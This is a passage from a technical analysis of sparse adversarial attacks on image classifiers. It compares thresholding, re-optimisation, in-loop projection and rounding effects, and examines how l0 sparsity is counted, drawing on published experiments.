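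At the other extreme, two entries might work only as a pair, so that F is proportional to δ₁ × δ₂. If thresholding deletes the second, scaling the first has no effect, so thresholding has picked the wrong positions.

The expansion needs care with image classifiers because many consist largely of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. While the same units stay active, the class scores change linearly with the input, so the margin has no second-order term. Interactions appear when the perturbation switches units on or off. For such networks, H is better understood as a summary of how the slopes change over the whole range of the perturbation than as a derivative at one point.

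### Measuring interactions

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) measures these dependencies with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are parts of the perturbation. The payoff v(S) of a group S is the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score when the attacker applies only the parts in S. A part's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the payoff, over all the groups it could join.

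The interaction between parts a and b is the difference between a's value when b is always present and its value when b is always absent. It equals a weighted average, over all groups S that contain neither part, of

v(S with a and b) − v(S with a) − v(S with b) + v(S).

A positive interaction means the two parts achieve more together than separately. For example, Wang and colleagues describe changes that form an edge in the image, where losing a few may spoil the whole pattern.

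If the second-order expansion is exact, terms that don't involve both a and b cancel, and every group S gives the same value, δ_a H_ab δ_b. Wang and colleagues prove this relation with a remainder for higher-order terms. In *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) add up the interactions over all pairs, including each entry paired with itself, and obtain δᵀHδ. This sum counts each pair of different entries twice, once in each order, so the expansion contains only half of it. The cross term that thresholding removes, δ_KᵀHδ_R, is the sum of the interactions between kept and removed entries.

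In the 2020 experiments, the average interaction for projected gradient descent, a standard multi-step attack, was positive on all four ImageNet networks tested, ranging from 0.42 to 0.93. The signs of these values are easier to trust than their sizes. If the values are averages over pairs of regions in the 16 × 16 grid that Wang and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, then under their formula, removing a single region would reduce the attack's margin by more than 100 points, which is implausible. The table may use a different scale from the formula.

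Two other attacks, modified to work better on networks they were not built against, had lower average interactions on every network. On one network the average was slightly below zero. How much the entries cooperate therefore depends on the attack as well as the network.

These measurements do not apply directly to the Carlini–Wagner attack. The 2020 paper's experiments allowed changes of up to 16 gray levels, whereas the Carlini–Wagner perturbations in the 2018 comparison had a root-mean-square change of about a third of a gray level on ImageNet. Halving a perturbation halves the linear term but divides the second-order term by four. If the curvature were similar, interactions would therefore matter far less in the smaller Carlini–Wagner perturbations.

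Zhang and colleagues also prove that the interactions can't sum to a negative number when the attack's payoff is the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers. The proof has little bearing on thresholding because it assumes that the class scores respond linearly to the input, as they do in a ReLU network while the same units stay active. The margin is a difference between two scores, so it is then linear too, and the entries don't interact in their effect on it. Any interaction in the loss comes from the curvature of the loss function. Whether the label flips depends on the margin, so the 2020 measurements, which used the scores directly, are better evidence of whether adversarial entries cooperate.

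### Does an entry's size show how much it matters?

Thresholding is based on the assumption that small entries are the ones an attack can best do without. The square-removal test in the 2019 follow-up by Xu and colleagues comes close to testing this. A square's size predicted its effect best for StrAttack, less well for EAD (a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack with an added ℓ1 penalty), and worst for the iterative fast gradient sign method. Xu and colleagues used the Pearson correlation, which measures how close the relation is to a straight line, and the Kendall correlation, which compares only the rankings.

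The linear model gives a benchmark for these results. For the smallest ℓ2 perturbation, removing a square G raises the margin by ‖δ_G‖² · ‖w‖²/m. Ranking the squares by ‖δ_G‖ would then give the same order as ranking them by their effect on the margin, so the Kendall correlation would be 1. The Pearson correlation would usually be lower, because the effect is proportional to ‖δ_G‖² rather than ‖δ_G‖.

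Sign-based attacks break this link because they move every entry by the same amount in each step, however steep its slope. In the single-step version, every 13 × 13 colour square has 507 entries of size ε and a norm of about 22.5ε, unless some pixels hit the limits of their range. Squares can therefore have the same norm even if they differ greatly in importance. The iterative version allows some variation, because a slope can change sign between steps, but Xu and colleagues explain its weak correlation the same way.

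For these attacks, keeping the largest entries is not much better than keeping random ones. On a linear classifier with Gaussian weights, a random fifth of a sign perturbation preserves 20% of the margin change. The fifth with the largest weights would preserve 44%, but you can't tell from the perturbation which entries those are. Thresholding picks the right positions for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation, but this does not hold for dense attacks in general.

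Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) found a similar result with a different method in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*. They divided each image into an 8 × 8 grid and ran attacks that could change only some of the regions. They counted a region as important if being able to change it let the attack succeed with a smaller perturbation. The important regions were usually the ones with the largest changes for the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack, but often not for an iterative sign attack. In one portrait, the changes were spread evenly over the whole picture, while the importance was concentrated on the face.

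The two attacks nevertheless relied on similar regions. The overlap between their importance maps averaged 0.68 to 0.76 across three networks and four datasets, where 1 means identical maps. The overlap between their maps of perturbation size averaged 0.47 to 0.67. Each average covers only 10 samples, so small differences between networks mean little, but the importance maps overlapped more than the size maps in all 12 combinations of network and dataset.

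You can't predict the effect of thresholding by adding up the effects of removing each square alone. If two squares produce a gain only when both are present, removing either one loses all of that gain, so the sum counts it twice. If either square can substitute for the other, removing one may barely weaken the attack, while removing both weakens it a lot. Xu and colleagues' measure also replaces any negative score change with a small positive number, so it can't identify squares whose removal would have helped the attack.

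### Telling the causes apart

An attack can fail after thresholding for three reasons: it had barely succeeded before, the small entries contributed a lot in total, or the kept entries worked only in combination with the removed ones. We can distinguish these causes on a single image. The margin before deletion shows how narrowly the attack succeeded. Multiplying the slopes at the original image by the removed entries gives an estimate of their direct contribution. If deletion reduces the margin by much more than that estimate, the difference comes from the network's non-linearity, which includes interactions between kept and removed entries.

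Raising κ also tests whether the attack lacks margin, because it makes the attack overshoot the decision boundary by more. In the Gaussian example an overshoot of 0.54m is enough, so if success still collapsed with an overshoot of several times m, that would suggest more than a lack of margin. Multiplying the kept entries by a common factor tests whether they are merely too small. If no factor within the valid pixel range restores success, the attack probably needs a different pattern of changes, and perhaps different positions. The 2018 comparison included neither test, although the 2019 follow-up reran attacks on only the more influential squares, and these usually succeeded.

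The 6.7% survival rate therefore doesn't show that the entries of a Carlini–Wagner perturbation interact. An exact minimum-norm attack on a linear classifier would have a survival rate of zero, even though the entries don't interact there. The few survivors could be images where the attack stopped slightly past the boundary, or where some of the deleted entries had partly cancelled the effect of the rest.

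The same applies to the random-deletion experiment on CIFAR-10. The researchers suggested that Carlini–Wagner perturbations might be more sensitive to removing entries because the entries depend on each other. A smaller margin would produce the same sensitivity, and the attack's objective gives a direct reason to expect one.

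## Does success return if the attack is optimised again within the smaller budget?

A dense attack that fails after thresholding may still succeed with k entries if those entries are then adjusted. On a linear classifier, multiplying the kept entries by a common factor is often enough. Real attacks can adapt much more than this, and success mostly returns when they do, although some ways of adapting work far better than others.

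### Five ways to reach k entries

These run from the least adaptation to the most:

1. Threshold once: run the dense attack to the end, keep the k largest entries, set the rest to zero, and check the label.
2. Threshold and rescale: keep the k largest entries and multiply them all by the same factor, raising it until the attack succeeds or the pixels run out of range.
3. Re-optimise on a fixed support: choose k positions, usually from a finished perturbation, and run the attack again with every other entry held at zero. The refinement stage that Xu and colleagues added to StrAttack does this after a small cut.
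4. Remove entries gradually: run the attack, drop the least useful entry or entries, run it again on the rest, and repeat until k remain or the attack fails. A dropped entry never returns.
5. Project in the loop: after every step of the attack, cut the perturbation back to k entries and continue from there. A dropped entry can return at a later step.

The six-entry perturbation from earlier, (19, −2, 0, 5, 1, −3), shows how optimising again can succeed where rescaling fails. Suppose again that the classifier is linear and that this perturbation reduces a margin of 2 to exactly zero. Each gray level of change in the first entry then lowers the margin by 0.095, and each gray level in the fourth lowers it by 0.025. Keeping only the 19 and the 5 leaves a margin of 0.07, which rescaling them to 19.7 and 5.2 removes. But if the first change has already raised its pixel to the maximum value, the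 19 can't grow and rescaling fails. Running the attack again on the same two positions still works because it can keep the 19 and raise the 5 to 7.8.

With a budget of one entry, success also depends on which position is kept. Thresholding keeps the first entry, 19, which lowers the margin by only 1.8 and can't be increased. Changing the fourth entry alone by 80 gray levels would succeed, provided its pixel value has that much room, but an attack restricted to the first position can't make that change. Gradual removal also misses this solution because, when two entries are left, it drops the fourth, which is contributing less at that point.

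### Running the attack again on fixed positions

The 2018 comparison did not run the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack a second time within the smaller budget. The 2019 follow-up by Xu and colleagues comes closest to doing so. They discarded the squares that scored lowest in their square-removal test, which together held 30% of the total score, and ran the attack again with changes allowed only in the remaining squares. The table gives their averages over 5,000 images for Inception v3, the ImageNet network also used in the 2018 comparison.

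| Attack | Entries before | Entries after | ℓ2 before | ℓ2 after | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 | 268,123 | 22,495 | 0.650 | 0.673 | 100% |
| EAD | 69,677 | 18,855 | 1.289 | 1.107 | 100% |
| StrAttack | 27,873 | 15,967 | 1.174 | 0.985 | 100% |
| Iterative fast gradient sign | 266,026 | 59,881 | 1.926 | 1.22 | 100% |

When re-optimised with 92% of its entries removed, the Carlini–Wagner attack still succeeded every time, and its ℓ2 norm rose by less than 4%. Matching StrAttack on ImageNet in 2018 required removing only about 80%. The re-optimised attack changed fewer entries than StrAttack did before StrAttack was also re-optimised. After both were re-optimised, the Carlini–Wagner attack changed 41% more entries than StrAttack, but its ℓ2 norm was 32% smaller. The two attacks are therefore much closer than the 6.7% survival rate suggests.

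Xu and colleagues selected squares by their measured effect, whereas the thresholding test selects single entries by size. Effect and size are fairly strongly correlated for the Carlini–Wagner attack, so selecting by size would probably have included many of the same squares. The attack might still have needed a larger ℓ2 norm or failed on some images.

The small rise in the ℓ2 norm is a little surprising. On a linear classifier, confining the perturbation to positions that supply 70% of the margin change would raise its norm by about 20%, a factor of 1/√0.7. The first run may not have found the smallest perturbation, which would have left the second run room to improve. The scores also come from removing one square at a time, so they needn't add up to the effect of removing many squares together.

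The ℓ0 figures need some caution. On the study's other network, a ResNet, the Carlini–Wagner attack went from 268,117 entries to 21,103, again with 100% success. A perturbation with 21,103 entries and the reported ℓ2 norm of 0.727 can have an ℓ1 norm of at most 106, but the reported average is 134. Averages over very different images can exceed this limit, but the entry count may also be too low. An ℓ1 norm of 134 would require about 34,000 entries at that ℓ2 norm. That would still be an 87% reduction, so the main finding would hold.

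Re-optimisation is much less effective when the positions are badly chosen. Xu and colleagues also tried restricting attacks to the part of the image that counted most towards the true class. In one StrAttack example, which changed "flatworm" to "knot", this restriction raised the perturbation's largest ℓ2 norm in any square from 0.25 to 1.2. They explain that a targeted attack must also raise the target class's score, and the pixels that do this best may lie elsewhere.

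### Removing pixels gradually

Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack turns their ℓ2 attack into a sparse one by repeated elimination. It starts with every pixel in the allowed set and repeats these steps:

1. Run the ℓ2 attack, changing only the allowed pixels.
2. At the resulting adversarial image, calculate the gradient g of the loss f.
3. For each allowed pixel, multiply its gradient by its change to estimate how much that change has lowered f.
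4. Return the pixel with the smallest estimated contribution to its original value, and remove it from the allowed set.

The process ends when the ℓ2 attack fails, and the last successful perturbation is the result. For each run, the constant c that weights f against distance starts at a very low value, such as 0.0001, and doubles until the attack succeeds. If c passes a fixed ceiling, such as 10 billion, the run fails. Each run starts from the previous solution instead of the original image, which saves many steps because removing one more pixel usually changes the best solution only slightly.

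Carlini and Wagner's printed formula for step 4 selects the pixel with the smallest value of g_i · δ_i. Taken literally, this would remove the most useful pixel, because the attack lowers f and a helpful change therefore has a negative product. Their explanation shows that they mean the pixel that has reduced f the least. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses the same product with a minus sign, which removes the ambiguity.

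Carlini and Wagner also tried the simpler rule of removing the pixel with the smallest change, but the final perturbations had an ℓ0 norm 1.5 times as high. The size of a pixel's change is therefore a usable but noticeably worse guide to which pixels an attack can do without, even when the attack re-optimises after every removal.

They don't explain the difference, but limits on pixel values may account for part of it. For the smallest ℓ2 perturbation of a linear classifier, the two rules agree because each entry's size is proportional to its slope. As fewer pixels are allowed to change, the remaining changes must grow, and more pixels reach black or white. A pixel close to its limit may change only slightly but can still contribute a lot if its slope is steep. Removing the smallest change would discard such a pixel too early.

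The next table compares this attack with StrAttack. The figures are averages for randomly chosen targets, and both attacks succeeded every time. Carlini and Wagner count altered pixels, so the third column gives the largest number of entries those pixels could contain.

| Dataset | Pixels changed, Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 | Entries at most | Entries changed, StrAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 16 | 119.4 |
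| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 39 | 487 |
| ImageNet | 410 | 1,230 | 52,328 |

On CIFAR-10, thresholding a Carlini–Wagner perturbation to StrAttack's ℓ0 norm would keep about 487 entries. The same ℓ2 attack, run again after each removal, needed at most 39 on average. The two papers trained their small networks separately and used different ImageNet images, but gaps of 7 to 42 times are too large to result from those differences. The Carlini–Wagner approach can therefore succeed well within StrAttack's ℓ0 budget, but it makes larger changes. Carlini and Wagner describe their ℓ0 examples on MNIST as visibly altered, while almost all of their ℓ2 examples look the same as the originals.

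Gradual removal doesn't find the smallest possible set of pixels, because it can't bring back a pixel it removed too early. Croce and Hein ran the Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 attack on a different network and compared it with CornerSearch, their own attack. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 100% of images and changed 16.6 pixels on average, while CornerSearch succeeded on 99.6% and changed 2.75. On MNIST, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on only 87.9% of images and changed 46.0 pixels on average, while CornerSearch succeeded on 97.4% and changed 9.2. The Carlini–Wagner attack took nearly five minutes per image on both datasets.

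The gradient rule seems to be a reasonable way to choose which pixels to remove. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tests it by stopping a sparse attack partway, removing each changed pixel in turn, and comparing how much progress is lost with the amount predicted by multiplying the gradient by the pixel's change. The rank correlation was 0.63 to 0.65 on four ImageNet models trained to resist attacks, and 0.43 on a standard ImageNet model. Predictions about which pixels to add were much worse, with correlations of 0.06 to 0.12. The removal rule was less reliable on CIFAR-10, where the correlation was 0.25 or lower on seven of 12 models.

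Other attacks remove pixels without the full cycle of re-optimisation. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) describes an attack that finds a sparse perturbation and then deletes its pixels one at a time, starting with the one estimated to have the least influence on the loss. It stops when a deletion makes the perturbation fail. This can only remove pixels that weren't needed for success, because it doesn't adjust the remaining changes.

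*RPATTACK* (2021), which concerns attacks on systems that locate objects in images, explains that deleting pixels after an attack has finished can weaken it, because the important pixels haven't changed enough to succeed alone. Its method selects pixels by size, as thresholding does, but removes them during the optimisation. Each time progress levels off, it deletes the changes smaller than a third of the average, then continues optimising so that the remaining pixels can compensate.

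### Projecting after every step

PGD₀, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2019, enforces the budget throughout the attack. It adapts projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the image in the direction that raises the model's loss and then brings it back within a limit. Each step of PGD₀ works as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss, divide it by its ℓ1 norm, and move the whole image by a fixed multiple of the result.
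2. Clip every pixel value to the valid range.
3. Keep the changes in the k pixels with the largest gain, and reset every other pixel to its original value.

If x is the original image, y is the image after the gradient step, and z is y after clipping, the gain of pixel i is

φ_i = Σ (y_ij − x_ij)² − Σ (y_ij − z_ij)², summed over its colour channels j.

This gain is how much closer the result stays to y, in squared distance, if the attack keeps the change to pixel i instead of resetting it. When clipping has no effect, y and z are equal, and the gain is the squared size of the change. PGD₀ therefore applies thresholding pixel by pixel after every step. Unlike in post-hoc thresholding, later steps can enlarge the kept changes or replace them.

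Replacing them can be difficult, though, as the six-entry example shows. Suppose an attack may keep only one entry after each step and currently holds the first, stuck at its limit of 19. It would succeed if it instead changed the fourth entry by 80 gray levels. But the first entry has the steeper slope, so each gradient step pushes it far past its limit, and this push counts towards its gain. The projection therefore keeps the first entry unless a single step moves the fourth by about 150 gray levels. *SegPAR* (2026) similarly describes PGD₀ as prone to local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves.

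Croce and Hein compared three attacks with a budget of 100 pixels on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones. They attacked the 89 of 100 images that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. PGD₀ succeeded on 35 images (39.3%), SparseFool on 44 (49.4%) and CornerSearch on 57 (64.0%). SparseFool approximates the decision boundary as flat and looks for a perturbation with a small ℓ1 norm, so it doesn't optimise for the ℓ0 budget directly. It still succeeded more often than PGD₀, which enforces the budget at every step, although a gap of nine images in so small a sample could be partly chance.

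CornerSearch doesn't use gradients. It sets each pixel in turn to each of the eight colours whose channels are all at their minimum or maximum, and records how the class scores change. It then ranks these single-pixel changes, combines several of the most promising at random, favouring those ranked highest, and increases the number of pixels until the label changes. On an image of 50,176 pixels, the first stage alone tests about 400,000 altered images.

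CornerSearch also used far more computing time: 953 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 13 for PGD₀ at a single budget and 17 for SparseFool. The result shows that in-loop projection does not guarantee a strong attack, but it doesn't show which method is best for a given amount of computation.

PGD₀ did much better on smaller images. With 20 steps and 10 random restarts, it was the strongest attack tested on MNIST for budgets of four pixels or more, and it came close to CornerSearch on CIFAR-10. Its strength depended heavily on the model. In another experiment, on 500 MNIST images with a budget of 15 pixels, PGD₀ reduced an ordinary model's accuracy to 3.6%, compared with 9.2% for CornerSearch. On a model trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, PGD₀ left accuracy at 60%, so testing with PGD₀ alone would have made the model look fairly robust, but CornerSearch reduced its accuracy to zero.

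The gradient is a likely cause of such failures. PGD₀ uses it to choose new pixels, and the measurements above suggest that gradients poorly predict how much adding a pixel helps the attack. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, whereas a sparse attack may turn a pixel from black to white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* makes this objection to several attacks that take a dense step and then make it sparse. It reports that PGD₀ and σ-zero failed on 1.8 to 5.8 times as many CIFAR-10 images as a combination of stronger sparse attacks.

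The choice of optimiser also matters outside the PGD₀ family. *A modified exact penalty approach for general constrained ℓ0-sparse optimization problems* (2025) compares three methods on 100 MNIST images. A method that deletes small entries after each gradient step changed about 17 entries on average. A penalty method for encouraging sparsity changed about 11 with one inner solver and about 29 with another. The deletion method was considerably faster than either penalty method.

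### Clipping a finished attack or optimising under the limit

The experiments so far compare attacks that differ in several ways at once. Shirian and colleagues isolated the effect of when an attack meets the limit. They used 4,750 CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly, and gave the attacks an ℓ1 budget of 4, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then capped every entry at 16 gray levels.

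Shirian and colleagues tested two attacks. APGD-L1 raises the model's loss as far as it can within a fixed ℓ1 budget. FMN-L1, the ℓ1 version of the Fast Minimum-Norm attack, searches for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. In one condition, they ran each attack without the cap and then reduced every entry above 16 gray levels to 16. In the other, they enforced the cap and the ℓ1 budget together throughout the attack.

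| Attack | Success without a cap | Clipped afterwards | Optimised under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-L1 | 95.58% | 46.72% | 92.21% |
| FMN-L1 | 95.96% | 3.83% | 91.94% |

Clipping a finished perturbation eliminated about half of APGD-L1's successes and nearly all of FMN-L1's. Optimising the attacks again under the cap brought both within about four percentage points of their uncapped success rates. The final perturbations met the same limits in both conditions, so the difference comes from the renewed optimisation.

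After each update, the attack projects the perturbation back into the allowed set. The projection subtracts the same amount from the size of every entry, stopping at zero, and then limits each entry to the cap and the valid pixel range. A numerical search finds the amount that brings the total within the ℓ1 budget. If the capped perturbation already fits, nothing is subtracted. When the cap stops one entry from growing, the attack can use the remaining budget on other entries, whereas clipping at the end leaves it unused.

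This experiment is analogous to the 2018 thresholding test, but clipping trims the largest entries, whereas thresholding deletes the smallest, and the attacks had an ℓ1 budget instead of an ℓ0 budget. Clipping also leaves the support unchanged, so an attack that adapts to the cap can spread its changes over more positions. An attack with an ℓ0 budget must instead make larger changes at fewer positions. The size of the recovery in this experiment therefore doesn't predict how much success would return after thresholding.

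The choice of cap also made a strong recovery more likely. Shirian and colleagues chose 16 gray levels because it was the tightest cap they tried at which each attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success on this network. A tighter cap of 8 gray levels reduced the recovery slightly, with APGD-L1 still succeeding on 86.5% of the images and FMN-L1 on 86.1%.

Clipping may have hurt FMN-L1 so much more because FMN-L1 stops at the decision boundary. Its perturbations have almost no margin, so even slight clipping could make them fail. APGD-L1 continues after the label has changed, so many of its perturbations probably had enough margin to survive the loss of some of their largest changes. The 3.83% of FMN-L1 perturbations that survived could include some for images so easy to attack that few or no entries exceeded the cap.

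This is an inference, since Shirian and colleagues don't report the margins before clipping. Their other figures make it less likely that the explanation is instead that FMN-L1 had taller peaks for the cap to cut off. On the full test set, the cap reduced the median largest entry by 73% for FMN-L1 and by 80% for APGD-L1. No capped entry can exceed 16 gray levels, so FMN-L1's median before capping was at most about 59 gray levels, whereas a related experiment gave a median of about 78 for APGD-L1. FMN-L1 could still have had a larger share of its total change above the cap, since these medians don't measure that share.

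Other minimum-norm attacks are fragile too. *Exploiting the Sensitivity of L2 Adversarial Examples to Erase-and-Restore* (2020) describes erasing random pixels from an image and filling the gaps from their surroundings, which tends to undo Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool attacks. The paper's explanation is that these attacks select every changed pixel deliberately, so each one contributes. A lack of spare margin could also explain the result, as in the random-deletion experiment.

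One could distinguish between the explanations for FMN-L1 by enlarging each of its perturbations to the full ℓ1 budget of 4 before clipping, as far as the pixel range allows. If the survival rate then rose to near APGD-L1's 47%, the missing margin would account for most of the difference. If it stayed close to 4%, the shape of the perturbations would be the more likely cause.

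## What should count as one changed entry?

Carlini and Wagner count changed pixels, while Xu and colleagues count changed entries, so the same ℓ0 norm means different things in their papers. Even with an agreed unit, the count depends on whether a change as small as one millionth of the pixel range is included.

### Entries, pixels and blocks

The perturbation (19, −2, 0, 5, 1, −3) changes five entries and two pixels, or one block if both pixels lie in the same block. The unit can also decide which attack looks sparser. Suppose a colour image has 4 × 4 pixels, split into four blocks of 2 × 2, and three perturbations all fool the classifier:

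| What the perturbation changes | Entries | Pixels | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The red value of one pixel in every block | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| All three colour values of two pixels in different blocks | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| All three colour values of three pixels in one block | 9 | 3 | 1 |

Each of the three is the sparsest by one of the counts.

This happens with real attacks too. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* introduces ATOS (Attack Through Overlapping Sparsity), which has one version that penalises changed entries and another that penalises changed pixels. The paper compares both with PGD₀ and with GSA-SCAD, which starts from a dense perturbation and gradually makes it sparser. The table shows averages over 1,000 ImageNet images for untargeted attacks on a ResNet-152 network. Every attack succeeded on every image.

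| Attack | Pixels | Entries | Entries per changed pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₀ | 393 | 1,179 | 3.0 |
| GSA-SCAD | 503 | 548 | 1.1 |
| ATOS, entry version | 131 | 141 | 1.1 |
| ATOS, pixel version | 98 | 256 | 2.6 |

PGD₀ changes fewer pixels than GSA-SCAD but more than twice as many entries. The order of the two ATOS versions also depends on whether we count pixels or entries. A pixel penalty does not increase when an attack changes the other two colours of an already changed pixel, so the attack usually changes them.

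Results counted in entries and in pixels can still bound each other. Any k entries lie in at most k pixels, and k pixels of a colour image contain 3k entries. The best possible attack on k pixels therefore succeeds at least as often as the best possible attack on k entries, and no more often than the best possible attack on 3k entries. Real attacks can violate these bounds because they don't always find the best perturbation.

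Carlini and Wagner count pixels because they don't consider it meaningful to let an attacker change one colour of a pixel but not the others. They count entries only when they compare their attack with others that do, such as the saliency-map attack. The ATOS paper also favours counting pixels, because a viewer sees a changed pixel however many of its colours the attack altered. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* sets its budget in pixels and lets each changed pixel take any valid colour. Pixels are a good unit when the attack is a sticker or the image comes from a camera, but an attacker who edits numbers in a stored file can change a single colour value, so entries are the natural unit there.

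Counting groups of entries makes the difference larger. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (Zhu, Chen and Wang, 2021) describes an attack that starts with a heavy penalty on changed entries and gradually relaxes it until the attack succeeds. A second version penalises changed groups of entries instead. On CIFAR-10, the group version changed 502 entries on average, in only 5.5 of the image's 80 groups, while the entry version changed 165 entries. On ImageNet, the group version changed 7,711 entries in 8.7 of 423 groups, while the entry version changed 2,706 entries. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many groups the entry version touched, but 165 entries scattered at random over a CIFAR-10 image would touch at least half of the 80 groups.

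The group counts also don't show how large the groups are. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, so its 80 groups average about 38 entries each, and 5.5 groups of average size could hold only about 211. The changed groups contain 502 changed entries, so they must be much larger than average. That makes sense, because the penalty is the same for large and small groups.

ATOS's block counts are not comparable with these. The paper slides an 8 × 8 window across the image one pixel at a time and counts every position where the window contains a change. A single changed pixel away from the edges lies in 64 such windows. Changing its neighbour adds eight more, while changing a distant pixel adds another 64. This is how an attack on CIFAR-10 could change 15 pixels and 146 "blocks".

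The 2018 thresholding test counted individual entries, which was probably the most lenient choice for the Carlini–Wagner attack. StrAttack's 487 entries on CIFAR-10 would fill about 41 blocks. Keeping the 41 strongest blocks of a Carlini–Wagner perturbation would leave about as many entries as keeping its 487 largest entries, but usually less of the squared norm, so it would preserve less of the margin change on a linear classifier.

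### Values that are almost zero

Many optimisers never set an entry to exactly zero. ATOS, for example, replaces the ℓ0 norm with a smooth function that adds, for each entry z,

1 − exp(−z²/(2σ²)).

This is close to 1 when z is much larger than σ and close to 0 when z is much smaller. Near zero, however, its slope is proportional to z, so each step removes a fixed fraction of the entry. The entry shrinks from 0.01 to 0.001 to 0.0001 but never reaches zero. StrAttack's soft-thresholding avoids this by setting weak blocks to zero, and Zhu and colleagues' attack does so by deleting all but the largest entries after each step.

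An exact ℓ0 norm counts these leftovers in full, so in practice one needs a tolerance, a size below which a change counts as zero. Suppose an optimiser returns this perturbation of four pixels, in gray levels:

(19, −2, 0.0003 | 5, 1, −3 | 0.4, −0.3, 0.02 | 0.0003, −0.0003, 0)

The entries of 0.0003 gray levels are about 10⁻⁶ on the usual scale from 0 to 1. The count depends heavily on the tolerance:

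| Tolerance, 0–1 scale | In gray levels | Entries | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.00001 | 0.003 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.00196 | 0.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 2.55 | 3 | 2 |

The same perturbation can have an ℓ0 norm anywhere from 3 to 11, depending on what counts as a changed entry. A tolerance needs to be stated with its input scale, because networks use different scales. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) gives examples from ImageNet networks. One version of Inception v3 takes inputs from −0.5 to 0.5 and another from −1 to 1, while versions of VGG and ResNet take gray levels with a mean subtracted. A tolerance of 0.001 is about a quarter of a gray level on the first scale, an eighth on the second and a thousandth on the third.

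### Rounding to whole gray levels

Ordinary image files store values as whole gray levels, and this rounding sets a tolerance. If the original values were whole numbers, saving an adversarial image removes every change smaller than 0.5/255, or about 0.00196. The perturbation above becomes (19, −2, 0 | 5, 1, −3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0), with five changed entries.

This only works if the original image also consists of whole gray levels. ImageNet images usually need resizing before a network can use them, and resizing creates fractional values. If someone rounds the adversarial image but not the resized original, the difference will include entries that the attack didn't change. Dropping the fraction instead of rounding also causes errors, because a change of −0.01 becomes −1 and a change of +0.9 disappears.

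Rounding to fewer levels also differs from simple thresholding because it can enlarge a small change. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) reduce the number of colour levels as a defence in *Feature Squeezing* and flag an input if this changes the model's prediction too much. With eight levels per colour, neighbouring levels are about 36 gray levels apart. Rounding then usually removes a change of one gray level, but near a rounding boundary it can turn that change into one of about 36.

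The mean size of a dense attack's changed entries gives a lower bound on the share that 8-bit rounding would remove. In the 2018 comparison on ImageNet, the Carlini–Wagner attack's nonzero entries averaged 0.19 gray levels in size. If a share s of them were at least half a gray level, the mean would be at least 0.5s, so s can be no more than 38%, and at least 62% of the changed entries would round to zero. The true share is probably higher. The earlier Gaussian estimate, based on the root-mean-square size, was 87%, and one based on the mean size would be 96%. The two estimates would agree if the entries were Gaussian.

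If the mean entry size is above half a gray level, we can infer almost nothing from it about how many entries rounding would remove. Zhu and colleagues retuned StrAttack to keep its largest changes near 0.05 of the full range, and ran it on ImageNet alongside another sparse attack, SAPF. Dividing their average ℓ1 norms by their average ℓ0 norms gives mean entry sizes of 0.63 gray levels for StrAttack and 0.55 for SAPF. With a mean of 0.55, rounding would remove no entries if they were all 0.55, but nearly all of them if 99.5% were just under 0.5 and the rest were about 12.

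The means show that these ℓ0 norms describe unrounded perturbations, because after rounding every nonzero entry is at least one gray level and the mean can't be lower than 1. This affects the comparison with Zhu and colleagues' own attack, which changed 2,706 entries on ImageNet, against 54,743 for SAPF and 55,410 for StrAttack. The entries their attack changed averaged about 10.5 gray levels, so rounding would probably remove few of them. It might remove a large share of the entries changed by SAPF and StrAttack, which could shrink the twentyfold gap considerably.

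Zhu and colleagues' attack keeps its entries large partly by monitoring this mean. If the mean falls below a set fraction of the largest change allowed, the algorithm treats the existing entries as underused, so it re-optimises them and adds new ones more slowly.

### Checking success after rounding

Like thresholding, rounding can undo an attack that only just succeeds. Reporting the success rate before rounding and the ℓ0 norm after it would combine measurements from two different images.

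Bu and colleagues measured how often rounding makes attacks fail. They ran 20 published tools, mostly with default settings, and checked each adversarial image again after rounding it to whole gray levels. Fourteen of the tools lost some of their successes, and eight of them lost more than half. The table shows five attacks on 100 ImageNet images that four standard networks had classified correctly.

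| Attack | Network | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 | Inception v3 | 100% | 10% |
| DeepFool | ResNet-34 | 100% | 23% |
| L-BFGS, an early small-perturbation attack | Inception v3 | 100% | 77% |
| Iterative fast gradient sign | Inception v3 | 100% | 100% |
| Saliency-map attack | VGG19 | 96% | 96% |

The iterative sign attack lost nothing because its steps are whole gray levels. The three attacks that lost successes all look for small perturbations. The networks and goals differ, so the table can't be used to rank the attacks. But saving the image was enough to cut success from 100% to 10%, a drop close to the one seen after thresholding in 2018.

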